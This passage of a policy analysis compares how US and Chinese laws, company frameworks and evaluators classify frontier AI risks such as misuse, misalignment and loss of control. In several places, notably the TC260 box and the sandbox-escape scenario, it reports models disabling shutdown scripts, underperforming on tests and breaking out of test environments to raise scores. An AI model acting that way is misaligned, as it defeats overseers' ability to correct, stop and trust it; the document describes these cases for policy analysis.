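None of the four layers specifically covers a system that resists correction or shutdown. The federal government may still produce a more complete list. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

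### California and New York

California's legislators named loss of control in a statute. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

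- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first item is misuse and the third is loss of control. The second could be either misuse or misalignment, because a criminal might deploy an agent and then stop supervising it, or an agent might commit a crime on its own. Legislators avoided the problem of proving what a machine intended by asking only what it did and whether anyone was supervising it.

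SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades the company's oversight. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not set the level of risk at which a company must stop.

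Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency office within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, so it would exclude an agent that broke into a website and hurt nobody. That incident might fall under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This category requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

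New York initially defined the risks differently. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from either a CBRN weapon or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The act did not list evading control separately, so a model that escaped control would have counted only once it had committed such a crime and caused harm on that scale.

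Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then rewrote the act largely on California's model. They adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which brought loss of control into New York's law. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

The administration prefers a single federal standard. Trump signed an order against "varying State laws" in December 2025, according to the White House's summary of his AI policy, and in March 2026 he proposed a legislative framework to Congress. The framework would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a policy database entry with a machine-written, unreviewed summary. If Congress passed such a law without a comparable definition of its own, binding American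 law could stop covering loss of control.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies classify models by capability because they have to make decisions about a model before anyone outside the company has used it. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each category, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the legal threshold in California.

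A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Of the risks with these thresholds, self-improvement is the closest to loss of control, because a system that can do AI research by itself could advance faster than people can keep up with. OpenAI put more direct signs of loss of control in a separate group of "research categories", which had no fixed thresholds. These signs include a model copying itself and surviving without help, undermining its safeguards, and deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging). The group also includes nuclear and radiological weapons.

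Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Two of the policy's four capability thresholds concern misuse. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one if it helps skilled teams produce new kinds. A third threshold concerns automated research in fields, including AI, where sudden progress could disrupt international security.

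The fourth covers sabotage by systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act autonomously and covertly to some extent. Anthropic asks whether such a system could plausibly act in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This is the most explicit treatment of misalignment in any of the American lists, because it covers the possibility that a developer's own system might work against the developer.

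Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy tied each threshold to safeguards that had to be ready before the company could go further. The 2026 edition separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and relied more on regular public risk reports. The change shows why company policy is weak evidence, since Anthropic could lower its own obligations without anyone's permission while describing the dangers in as much detail as before.

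The table sets the three kinds of risk beside the duty that follows from each text.

| Text | Misuse | Misalignment | Loss of control | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's mandate | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | "Covert, malicious behavior", in adversaries' systems only | No mention | None; testing is voluntary |
| White House accord | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats | "Alignment"; unintended hacking | No separate item | Controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary |
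| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Deception that subverts the developer's controls | "Evading the control" of developer or user | Published framework and incident reports, with penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Similar, with reports within 72 hours |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Biological, chemical and cyber capability | Sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as research categories | Self-improvement; self-replication as a research category | Safeguards before release or during development, self-imposed |
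| Anthropic's policy (2026) | Known and new chemical or biological weapons | Sabotage by a trusted system | Partly under sabotage and automated research | Risk reports and safeguards, self-imposed |

### Who takes loss of control most seriously?

The documents mostly support the common claim that the states and companies worry about runaway AI while the federal executive does not. California made evasion of control part of a legal definition and attached reporting duties to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have categories for the abilities a system would need to escape supervision. The federal testing mandate contains nothing comparable, and the June order rules out licensing, the most obvious legal remedy.

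Trump's remarks suggest the same. In September, when he agreed to an alert channel with Xi, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Four days after that summit ended, he signed the accord, which he described as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. He objects to precautions because they could slow the US in a race, and that objection would apply to any binding rule, whichever danger it addressed.

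The main evidence on the other side is Bessent's speech of 10 November, in which he spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He meant AI in general, not only weapons, so the phrase covers much of what researchers mean by keeping control. The speech and the accord's clause on unintended hacking suggest that the administration had become more worried about uncontrolled systems since it wrote the Action Plan. After Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted moderate regulation for safety.

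But Bessent's remarks did not impose a duty on any developer. So far, the federal executive has changed what its officials say and what it asks companies to promise. The federal executive and the states therefore differ mainly in what they legally require of developers.

The companies are harder to classify because they describe loss of control in more detail than anyone else in the table, yet they continue to build the systems they describe and set their own thresholds. They can give more detail partly because they see their models first and have the most technical staff. California's law mostly requires disclosure, which is less than the company policies appear to require, but a company cannot rewrite the law when a competitor gets ahead. The states have therefore gone furthest in binding developers, though only for disasters above a high threshold and for a few kinds of incident.

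### Chinese AI as a risk category

Federal documents treat China's progress in AI, and the Chinese models themselves, as a danger to national security, a category with no counterpart in the scientists' report. The Action Plan opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition by an American security think tank, reproduces the reasoning that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. On this view, even a reliable, harmless Chinese model would be a problem, because it would help China set the standards.

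A second worry is the risk to Americans who use Chinese products. CAISI's mandate covers backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, as well as those systems' capabilities, their adoption abroad and the state of international competition. In its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI warned that security flaws and censorship might put developers, consumers and national security at risk. CAISI also tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking for political content. The model's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of a set of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% for its answers in English.

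CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, shows how it measures China's progress. CAISI (2026) ran the model on its own cloud servers and compared it with American models on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick those that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

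To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, in which the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. Statisticians then find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. The advantage over a plain average is that CAISI can put models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests.

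CAISI put the models' abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

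The gap varied widely by field. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% in one mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. DeepSeek trailed by much more on abstract reasoning puzzles (46% to 79%), a programming test that CAISI keeps secret (44% to 78%) and hacking challenges (32% to 71%). CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of American models only two months old.

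The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticised the result. CAISI's chart showed a growing American lead, but an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. The Decoder added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", since it belongs to a government competing with China.

The objection applies more strongly to the trend than to the eight-month gap. Epoch AI, a research institute with its own index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI's figure is close to that average. CAISI's own tests also don't explain the whole result, because DeepSeek was far behind on reasoning puzzles written by an independent foundation too. The weighting is debatable. CAISI counted the five fields equally, but in this comparison it used only one benchmark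 each for abstract reasoning and hacking, so two tests on which DeepSeek did badly made up two-fifths of the score. Outsiders also cannot check the secret programming test, though its secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the answers.

CAISI's next major result does not fit well with a widening gap between American and Chinese models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that a Beijing company released in June. The model's overall ability matched that of an American model about six months older, and its lag in hacking was only about four months. The assessment is also fair to the model in places, reporting that none of 31 publicly known attacks meant to hijack an AI agent succeeded against it.

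The same assessment mixes concerns about rivalry with concerns about misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on browser software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI cautions that these figures are a lower bound, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

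A month or so later, American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, in a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers judged that, with a person directing it and access to the network already gained, it could attack small and weakly defended businesses by itself. Criminals in either country could use it for that. The leading American models have closed weights, so their developers can monitor customers and cut them off. American open-weight models would lack that safeguard, and one heading of the Action Plan encourages American companies to release them.

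## Where the two sets of categories match and where they only seem to

The Chinese and American lists do not line up neatly, partly because they cover different kinds of things. TC260 sorts risks by where they arise. California's legislators described outcomes, such as deaths and property damage, while OpenAI and Anthropic track abilities that a model might gain. NIST's general guidance on AI risk describes the qualities of a trustworthy system and does not prescribe types of risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contrasts this approach with Framework 1.0.

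A comparison therefore has to be based on the harm, meaning what happens and who or what causes it. In the table, "match" means both countries' documents describe the same harm with the same cause. "Partial match" means they agree on part of the description, or an important document on one side leaves the harm out. "None" means only one side lists the harm, or the two sides fear opposite things.

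| Danger | Chinese category | American category | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Application risk | Misuse, in federal, state and company texts | Match | Both fear that AI will help non-experts make weapons |
| Cyber misuse | Application risk | Misuse, in federal and company texts | Partial match | Both fear criminals, but each also fears the other country |
| Loss of control | Derivative risk and governing principle | Named in state law, partly covered by company policies | Partial match | The federal testing mandate leaves it out |
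| Misalignment | Inherent risk in Framework 3.0 | Company policies, California's law, the White House accord | Match | Both describe models that deceive people or break into systems unasked |
| Open-weight release | Inherent and application risk | No category of its own | Partial match | Both know that users can remove safeguards, and both promote open models |
| Political content | Application risk, backed by binding law | None; censorship counts as a fault | None | What China requires, American testers criticise |
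| Labour effects | Derivative risk | None among frontier risks | None | Only the international scientists' report lists them beside the other dangers |
| Supply chains | Inherent risk, from foreign restrictions | Danger from Chinese products | None | Each side sees the other as the source |

In 2024, TC260's Framework 1.0 covered misalignment only in its last entry, about a future AI that seizes power. Framework 3.0 lists "behaviour departing from expectations" among the inherent risks of models. According to the framework, a model trying to finish a task may break rules, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.

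A box in the text describes cases from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real external systems to raise their scores. Most of this resembles American safety research, and OpenAI's research category for sandbagging and California's clause on deception cover much of the same behaviour.

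Loss of control gets only a partial match, despite California's law, because Washington, not Sacramento, negotiates with Beijing.

On open-weight models, TC260 now writes that users might remove, weaken or bypass a model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy at once. CAISI gave much the same warning about GLM-5.2. In the state television interview with Wen Yuheng, which 华侨网 also carried, the presenter said that version 3.0 of the framework prohibits certain acts when downloading and using open models. But TC260 criticises closed models in the same entry, because only their makers design the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. The leading American companies sell closed models, so this criticism applies mostly to them. Each side can therefore point to a weakness in the other's preferred way of releasing AI.

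### Three events in both schemes

Suppose someone with no training in biology downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and asks it how to grow a dangerous pathogen. In China, this is an application risk under the entry on weapons knowledge, and the missing safeguards are an inherent risk. In the United States, it counts as misuse under every text that covers biological weapons, and it matches OpenAI's "High" threshold almost exactly.

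The US and Chinese categories both cover the misuse of a downloaded model, whether an American misuses a Chinese model or a Chinese user misuses an American one. They also share a weakness, because both consist mainly of measures for developers, who can no longer do anything about misuse once a model has been downloaded.

Suppose a company tests how well its agent can hack inside a sealed environment. The agent finds a flaw, gets out and enters another firm's network, because the answers to the test are stored there. TC260 would place the agent's conduct under inherent risks and the intrusion under a new application risk, in which an agent with a legitimate task independently forms the intention to attack. If the company then failed to stop the agent, the derivative risk of AI escaping human control would also apply.

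Americans would call the event misalignment. The companies that signed the White House accord promised their models would not do this. California might not require a report because nobody was hurt.

So far the two schemes agree fairly well, but they diverge when an agent enters a network in the other country. Each government has one category for accidents and another for attacks by a rival, and an intrusion from abroad fits both, so the overlap is only partial. China's Ministry of State Security could classify an American agent's intrusion into a Chinese network as an attack, because its minister already lists American models among the threats to Chinese infrastructure. A Chinese agent's intrusion into an American network would fall under CAISI's mandate to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems.

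In the third event, a chatbot gives a user in China a sympathetic account of a banned political movement. Chinese law forbids content that incites subversion, and TC260 listed "ideological security" in Framework 1.0 among the things that AI-generated content can threaten. Repeated prompts on the subject could also get the user suspended. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a TC260 requirement that providers suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

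No American list has a category for this event. CAISI tests for the opposite fault, and has measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Communist Party talking points. Training that helps a Chinese developer satisfy its regulator will therefore count against it in an American evaluation. The two countries could run a joint test of biological knowledge, but they would want opposite results from a test of political content.

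### What a systematic comparison found

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares the two countries' documents much more systematically. In April 2024, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 44 texts, 30 Chinese and 14 American, most of them from 2023 or later. They took the government texts from a database of digital policy and a report on China by Concordia AI, and added white papers and model descriptions from companies. They left out state and provincial rules to compare national positions. They also left out international declarations and think-tank reports to focus on what each country tells its own people.

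Researchers fluent in Chinese and English went through the texts line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance measure discussed. They adapted the labels from the categories of AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents at Georgetown University. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of it pointed to different understandings or emphases.

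| Overlap | Risks | Governance measures |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

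The United States and China agreed more about the risks than about how to address them, and they agreed most about the mildest risks. Both want reliable AI products whose users know what they are using, but neither needs the other's help to get them.

The "dangerous capabilities" row matters most for frontier AI, and its moderate grade averages quite different results. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement on CBRN weapons and some on hacking. AI that copies itself or evades oversight came up far more often in American texts than in Chinese ones, and concern about AI's ability to persuade people was mostly American.

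Even on weapons, the two countries were assessing different things. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tested models for hazardous chemicals but classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. That kind of test checks whether a model will produce forbidden text. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A model that refused to name a nerve agent could pass the Chinese test but still fail the American one if it solved a production problem for someone who never used the name. Since 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has run tests much more like the American ones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes an observation that the laboratory's evaluations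 show "closer convergence" with those in the United States.

The results depend heavily on who wrote the passages the study collected. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the 189 American ones, so the study largely compares Chinese companies and officials with the Biden administration. Its main American source was the 2023 order, which Trump has since rescinded, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. They also gathered their documents five months before TC260 published its first framework.

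Counting mentions has limits beyond the age of the documents. A sentence in a company's white paper counts the same as one in a binding regulation. Frequent mention of a danger doesn't show that a government would spend money or political capital on it, or accept the other government's help. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly concede that common ground does not necessarily show where dialogue would be most valuable. They also used no formal measure of agreement between coders, so another team might have drawn the line between moderate and weak elsewhere. Repeating the study today under the same rules would leave out California's law and make American concern about loss of control look smaller than it is.

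How much the two sides seem to agree also depends on how broad the categories are. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes an earlier classification called AIR 2024, which groups 314 kinds of risk under four headings. The risks come from European, American and Chinese rules and from the policies of 16 companies. Washington and Beijing can both endorse one of the headings, "content safety", but the third event above shows that their agreement on it would mean little.

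### What the experts have said

Wasil and Durgin's 2024 collection of public statements is often cited as evidence that the two countries share a fear of extreme risks. They searched for terms such as "existential risk" and the Chinese for "artificial general intelligence" (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work), and favoured statements from officials, senior professors and people at leading AI companies.

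Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University compared AI with nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Canadian Yoshua Bengio warned a Senate committee about extreme risks. Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

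Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks from AI. Their search can show that some people in both countries are worried, but not how many experts disagree, or whether the worried ones have more influence in Beijing or in Washington. They acknowledged that their method was subjective and that they had not tried to characterise the debate about how likely the risks are. They also noted that only the Chinese material treated speech against socialist values as a danger from AI.

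Their most useful item is TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI, in which the committee told service providers to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. Because this was an instruction to Chinese companies, it is better evidence of official concern than a professor's lecture.

Newer statements are more specific. In April 2026, scientists from China and the West met in London for the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill might have some of a state's hacking abilities. They asked governments to act together against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse.

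The nearest thing to a joint list of risks is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in November. Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors included Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and several Western institutes. They sorted the risks into five groups: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and "catastrophic and existential" risks. The last group includes loss of control, deception and self-replication. They judged the first three groups the most pressing because those had already caused considerable harm.

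This list is weaker evidence of agreement between governments than it seems. The contributors did not speak for their countries, and they included no American AI developer or government agency. The list also does not cover military uses, and its term "information integrity" could mean either fact-checking or censorship.

The same people also appear repeatedly in these sources. Zhang appears in Wasil and Durgin's collection, took part in the London meeting and contributed to the World Internet Conference's work. Bengio was also in London. The statements come from one circle of colleagues, so they are not independent findings. Still, this circle includes people who advise both governments, and its warnings about deception and self-replication have since appeared in TC260's documents.

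In September, Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how to frame and rank them, according to Outlook India. His summary is fair, but it describes experts' views rather than the documents compared in the table above, where three rows have no match.

### Human control and the Party's control

Some apparent matches rest on a term that means different things to the two governments. The most important is "human control", an idea both Xi and Bessent have used. TC260's Framework 3.0 makes it a principle that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan and Singer read the Chinese concern as a fear that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. A Korean commentary in OhmyNews draws a sharper contrast, arguing that the United States sees the danger as technology that gets beyond human beings, while China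 sees it as technology that gets beyond the order of the state and society.

The Korean version is too simple. TC260's examples of models that disable their shutdown scripts have nothing to do with public order, and CAISI spends much of its effort on the threat from a rival state. But the two readings lead to different conclusions in some cases. If an operator wants a chatbot to criticise the Party and it does so, nobody has lost control under California's definition, but a Chinese regulator would regard the chatbot as a failure of control and could order the operator to take it offline.

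Researchers have not settled what "loss of control" means either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that work on the subject often does not define control. It also argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. On this view, a government could lose control of events during a wave of automated cyberattacks even if every AI system involved was obeying a criminal.

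The ambiguity of "control" matters little for a runaway agent, because if nobody can switch it off, its user, its developer and the Party have all lost control of it. The ambiguity would cause trouble in a broad joint statement. If both governments promised to keep AI "under human control", Beijing could cite the promise to support its censorship rules and Washington could cite it to support requiring a human decision before a missile launch, with both using the words in their normal sense.

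### Unreliable output

TC260 explained that the entry on "unreliable output" in Framework 1.0 is about hallucination, in which a model presents something untrue or unreasonable as fact. A chatbot that invents a court ruling is making this kind of mistake. An English reader could easily take the entry for the Chinese version of misalignment, but that is a different problem, because a misaligned system may be accurate about the law and still delete the tests it has been told to pass.

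The two faults also need different remedies. Better data and fact-checking reduce hallucination, but they would not stop a model from deceiving its testers, and a more accurate model might deceive them better. This is a reason for caution about the "strong" agreement on reliability that Siddiqui and colleagues found, because that agreement concerns whether a product works as required. TC260's Framework 3.0 lists the two faults separately, as hallucination and as behaviour that departs from expectations.

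"Alignment" can also mean different things in the two countries. Framework 3.0 attributes unreliable safeguards partly to insufficient "safety alignment", which sounds like the American usage. In a later entry, TC260 warns that false or biased training data can disturb a model's alignment with values and even lead it to output illegal information, which in China includes political speech. A Chinese company's report on its model's alignment may therefore cover both whether the model obeys its operators and whether it avoids forbidden topics, while American testers would want to know only whether it obeys.

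### American export controls as an AI risk

In Framework 1.0, TC260 warned that "certain countries" might use export restrictions and other "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the global AI supply chain. Framework 3.0 says that individual countries do use technological monopoly and export controls in this way. It names no country but clearly means the United States. It also adds services to the chips, software and tools that China could lose. Renting computing power abroad, which the US chip rule of November 2026 targets, is one such service.

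TC260 classifies export bans as an inherent risk, which puts a decision by the US Commerce Department in the same category as poisoned data. This is odd because a hallucination comes from the way a model works, and even a planted backdoor exploits a weakness in the software, but an export ban comes from a government. TC260 appears to reason that computing power is part of the technology, so a cut in supply counts as a failure of the system.

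The entry makes American policy one of the dangers the two countries are supposed to discuss. An American official can see chip controls as reducing AI risk, since they slow down a rival whose systems might be dangerous. A Chinese official who follows the framework sees the controls as an AI risk, and so can raise them in any meeting on AI safety. If both sides agreed only to "reduce the risks of AI", they would have agreed to opposite policies on chips.

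OhmyNews calls this the most notable clause in the document. It also reports that the framework's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Those principles suit countries that the US presses to keep out Chinese technology.

In Framework 1.0, TC260 told Chinese developers that the models and algorithms they supply abroad must comply with export control requirements. China objects to other countries' controls, not to export controls as such. This makes the entry look more like a statement of national interest than a finding about technology. American negotiators could reasonably set it aside and still take the entries on weapons and deceptive models at face value.

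### Who the Chinese documents are for

If TC260 writes what foreigners want to read, even the good matches in the table are weak evidence that US and Chinese views overlap. The English editions support this suspicion, and so do several public statements. The official statement on version 2.0, which Geopolitechs translated, refers to governance that "transcends borders". A Chinese scholar told China Daily that the same version brought China further into line with international norms. According to ETV Bharat, the foreign ministry's spokesman cited version 3.0 to reporters in September 2026 and added that no single country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should play the main role.

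Chinese industry has made similar gestures. In July 2025, CAICT and other Chinese institutions released AI safety commitments for companies at an international conference in Shanghai, with Bengio and other foreign scientists present. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that the new text built on commitments from December 2024. Its two main additions, frontier risks and international cooperation, would both interest a foreign audience.

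The opposing evidence is mostly routine, which makes it more convincing. Diplomats have no use for instructions on how to revoke a retired agent's credentials, and the first framework led to labelling standards in China. Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 mainly a domestic document and expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They cite a Chinese-language explainer in which Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told domestic readers that the discussion of extreme risks was among the most important changes.

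A document can serve both domestic and foreign audiences. TC260 released its ethics guidelines at a domestic conference in Nanning in May 2026, and *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) presented them to English readers as "a Chinese approach". Asking which entries are also used outside the bilingual text is more useful than asking which audience it was written for, and the answer differs from one danger to the next.

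Weapons are the closest match in the table, but there is reason to doubt it. Siddiqui and colleagues report that in 2024 TC260 mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a domestic safety standard, then removed the mention in a later draft. The danger still appears in Framework 1.0, which is not binding and has an English edition. The drafters may have had a technical reason for the removal, such as a plan to deal with weapons elsewhere, but this is also what one would expect if the Framework entry were partly for show.

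China's domestic record on misbehaving AI systems is better. TC260 had told Chinese providers to watch for deceptive and self-copying models before it published any framework. The agent policy of May 2026 and the mandatory standard now in draft add to this record. Even so, Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing currently gives development more weight than risk, in both its statements and its actions. An agent that breaks into a Chinese bank would still be a problem for a government with those priorities.

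## When a shared danger gives rivals reason to act together

The Chinese government can fear runaway AI agents without having any reason to work with the United States on them. Governments also share a fear of floods, tax evasion and heart disease, and they mostly deal with those alone. The case for joint action on a danger, here called X, has five steps:

1. Both governments fear X.
2. X crosses borders, so an event in one country can harm the other.
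3. Each government can do something that lowers the other's exposure to X.
4. The joint measure costs each side less than it saves.
5. Each side can tell whether the other complies.

If all five steps hold, each government has a selfish reason to take part, even if it dislikes the other. Comparing documents tests only the first step. Siddiqui and colleagues found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, so whether the governments have that reason usually depends on the other four steps.

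Political content fails at step 1 because Washington doesn't consider it a harm when a chatbot praises a movement that Beijing has banned. Beijing might welcome American help in stopping such praise, but Washington would gain nothing by helping.

For most unreliable products, the case for cooperation fails at step 2 because the harm stays in one country. If an Ohio hospital's chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the error harms patients there, not in China. The strong agreement on reliability that Siddiqui and colleagues found therefore gives the two countries little reason to work together.

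The danger from an open-weight model that is already public fails at step 3. Both governments fear that a terrorist will use such a model to make a pathogen, which would cross borders. But once thousands of people have copies, neither government can protect the other by restraining its own developers. Such restraint could have worked before the release, so the same danger would have passed this step then.

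At step 4, suppose the two governments want to estimate together how much damage AI-driven hacking could do to their power grids. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that such research may require detailed knowledge of the infrastructure at risk. Each side would have to show its rival where its grid is weakest, which could easily do more harm than the study would prevent.

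Step 5 fails for a promise that no AI system will attack the other country's grid unless a person orders it. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control, and the victim might struggle to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai adds that the two countries need a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, each could use the same words to justify a different degree of machine autonomy, and claim to keep the promise while breaking it as the other understood it.

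### A rule for weighing costs

Step 4 amounts to a simple decision rule. A government should take part if

Δp × H > C + R

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of the harm, H is the size of the harm, C is the government's own direct cost and R is the cost to it of helping its rival.

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm would do 100 units of damage to a country and that a joint measure cuts its probability from 30% to 20%. The measure then prevents 10 units of damage on average. If the government loses 5 units to staff, equipment and delays, it comes out 5 ahead and should join. Now suppose the measure also teaches the rival something that narrows the government's lead, and the government values that loss at 8. Its losses then total 13, so it would be 3 worse off and should stay out, even though it fears the harm as much as before.

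The benefit of a joint measure is only the risk reduction that the government could not achieve alone. If it could achieve 7 of the 10 points by protecting its own networks, the joint measure adds only 3 points. Those points are worth 3, which no longer covers the measure's direct cost.

The rule also has to leave both countries better off. If Washington would gain 5 and Beijing would lose 3, Beijing will refuse unless Washington offers it something worth more than 3 on another issue. Such a bargain is possible, but it ties the AI measure to the rest of the relationship, which selective coordination is meant to avoid.

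Two governments can name the same danger and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to act. If one values the harm at 1,000, a 10-point reduction in its probability saves 100, and either cost would matter little. If the other accepts the original figure of 100 but expects a reduction of only one point, it saves 1 and should do nothing. Views on loss of control differ at least this much, even among experts within one country, and a document that lists the danger usually gives neither the size of the harm nor the expected reduction. Nobody has a reliable probability for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the rule is more useful for finding where governments disagree than for resolving the disagreement.

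### Relative gains

The loss R arises because the United States and China are rivals. Either country could object to a measure that makes both safer if the other gains more from it. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". Anyone who took that literally would see anything that helps China catch up as a loss, even if it also made Americans safer.

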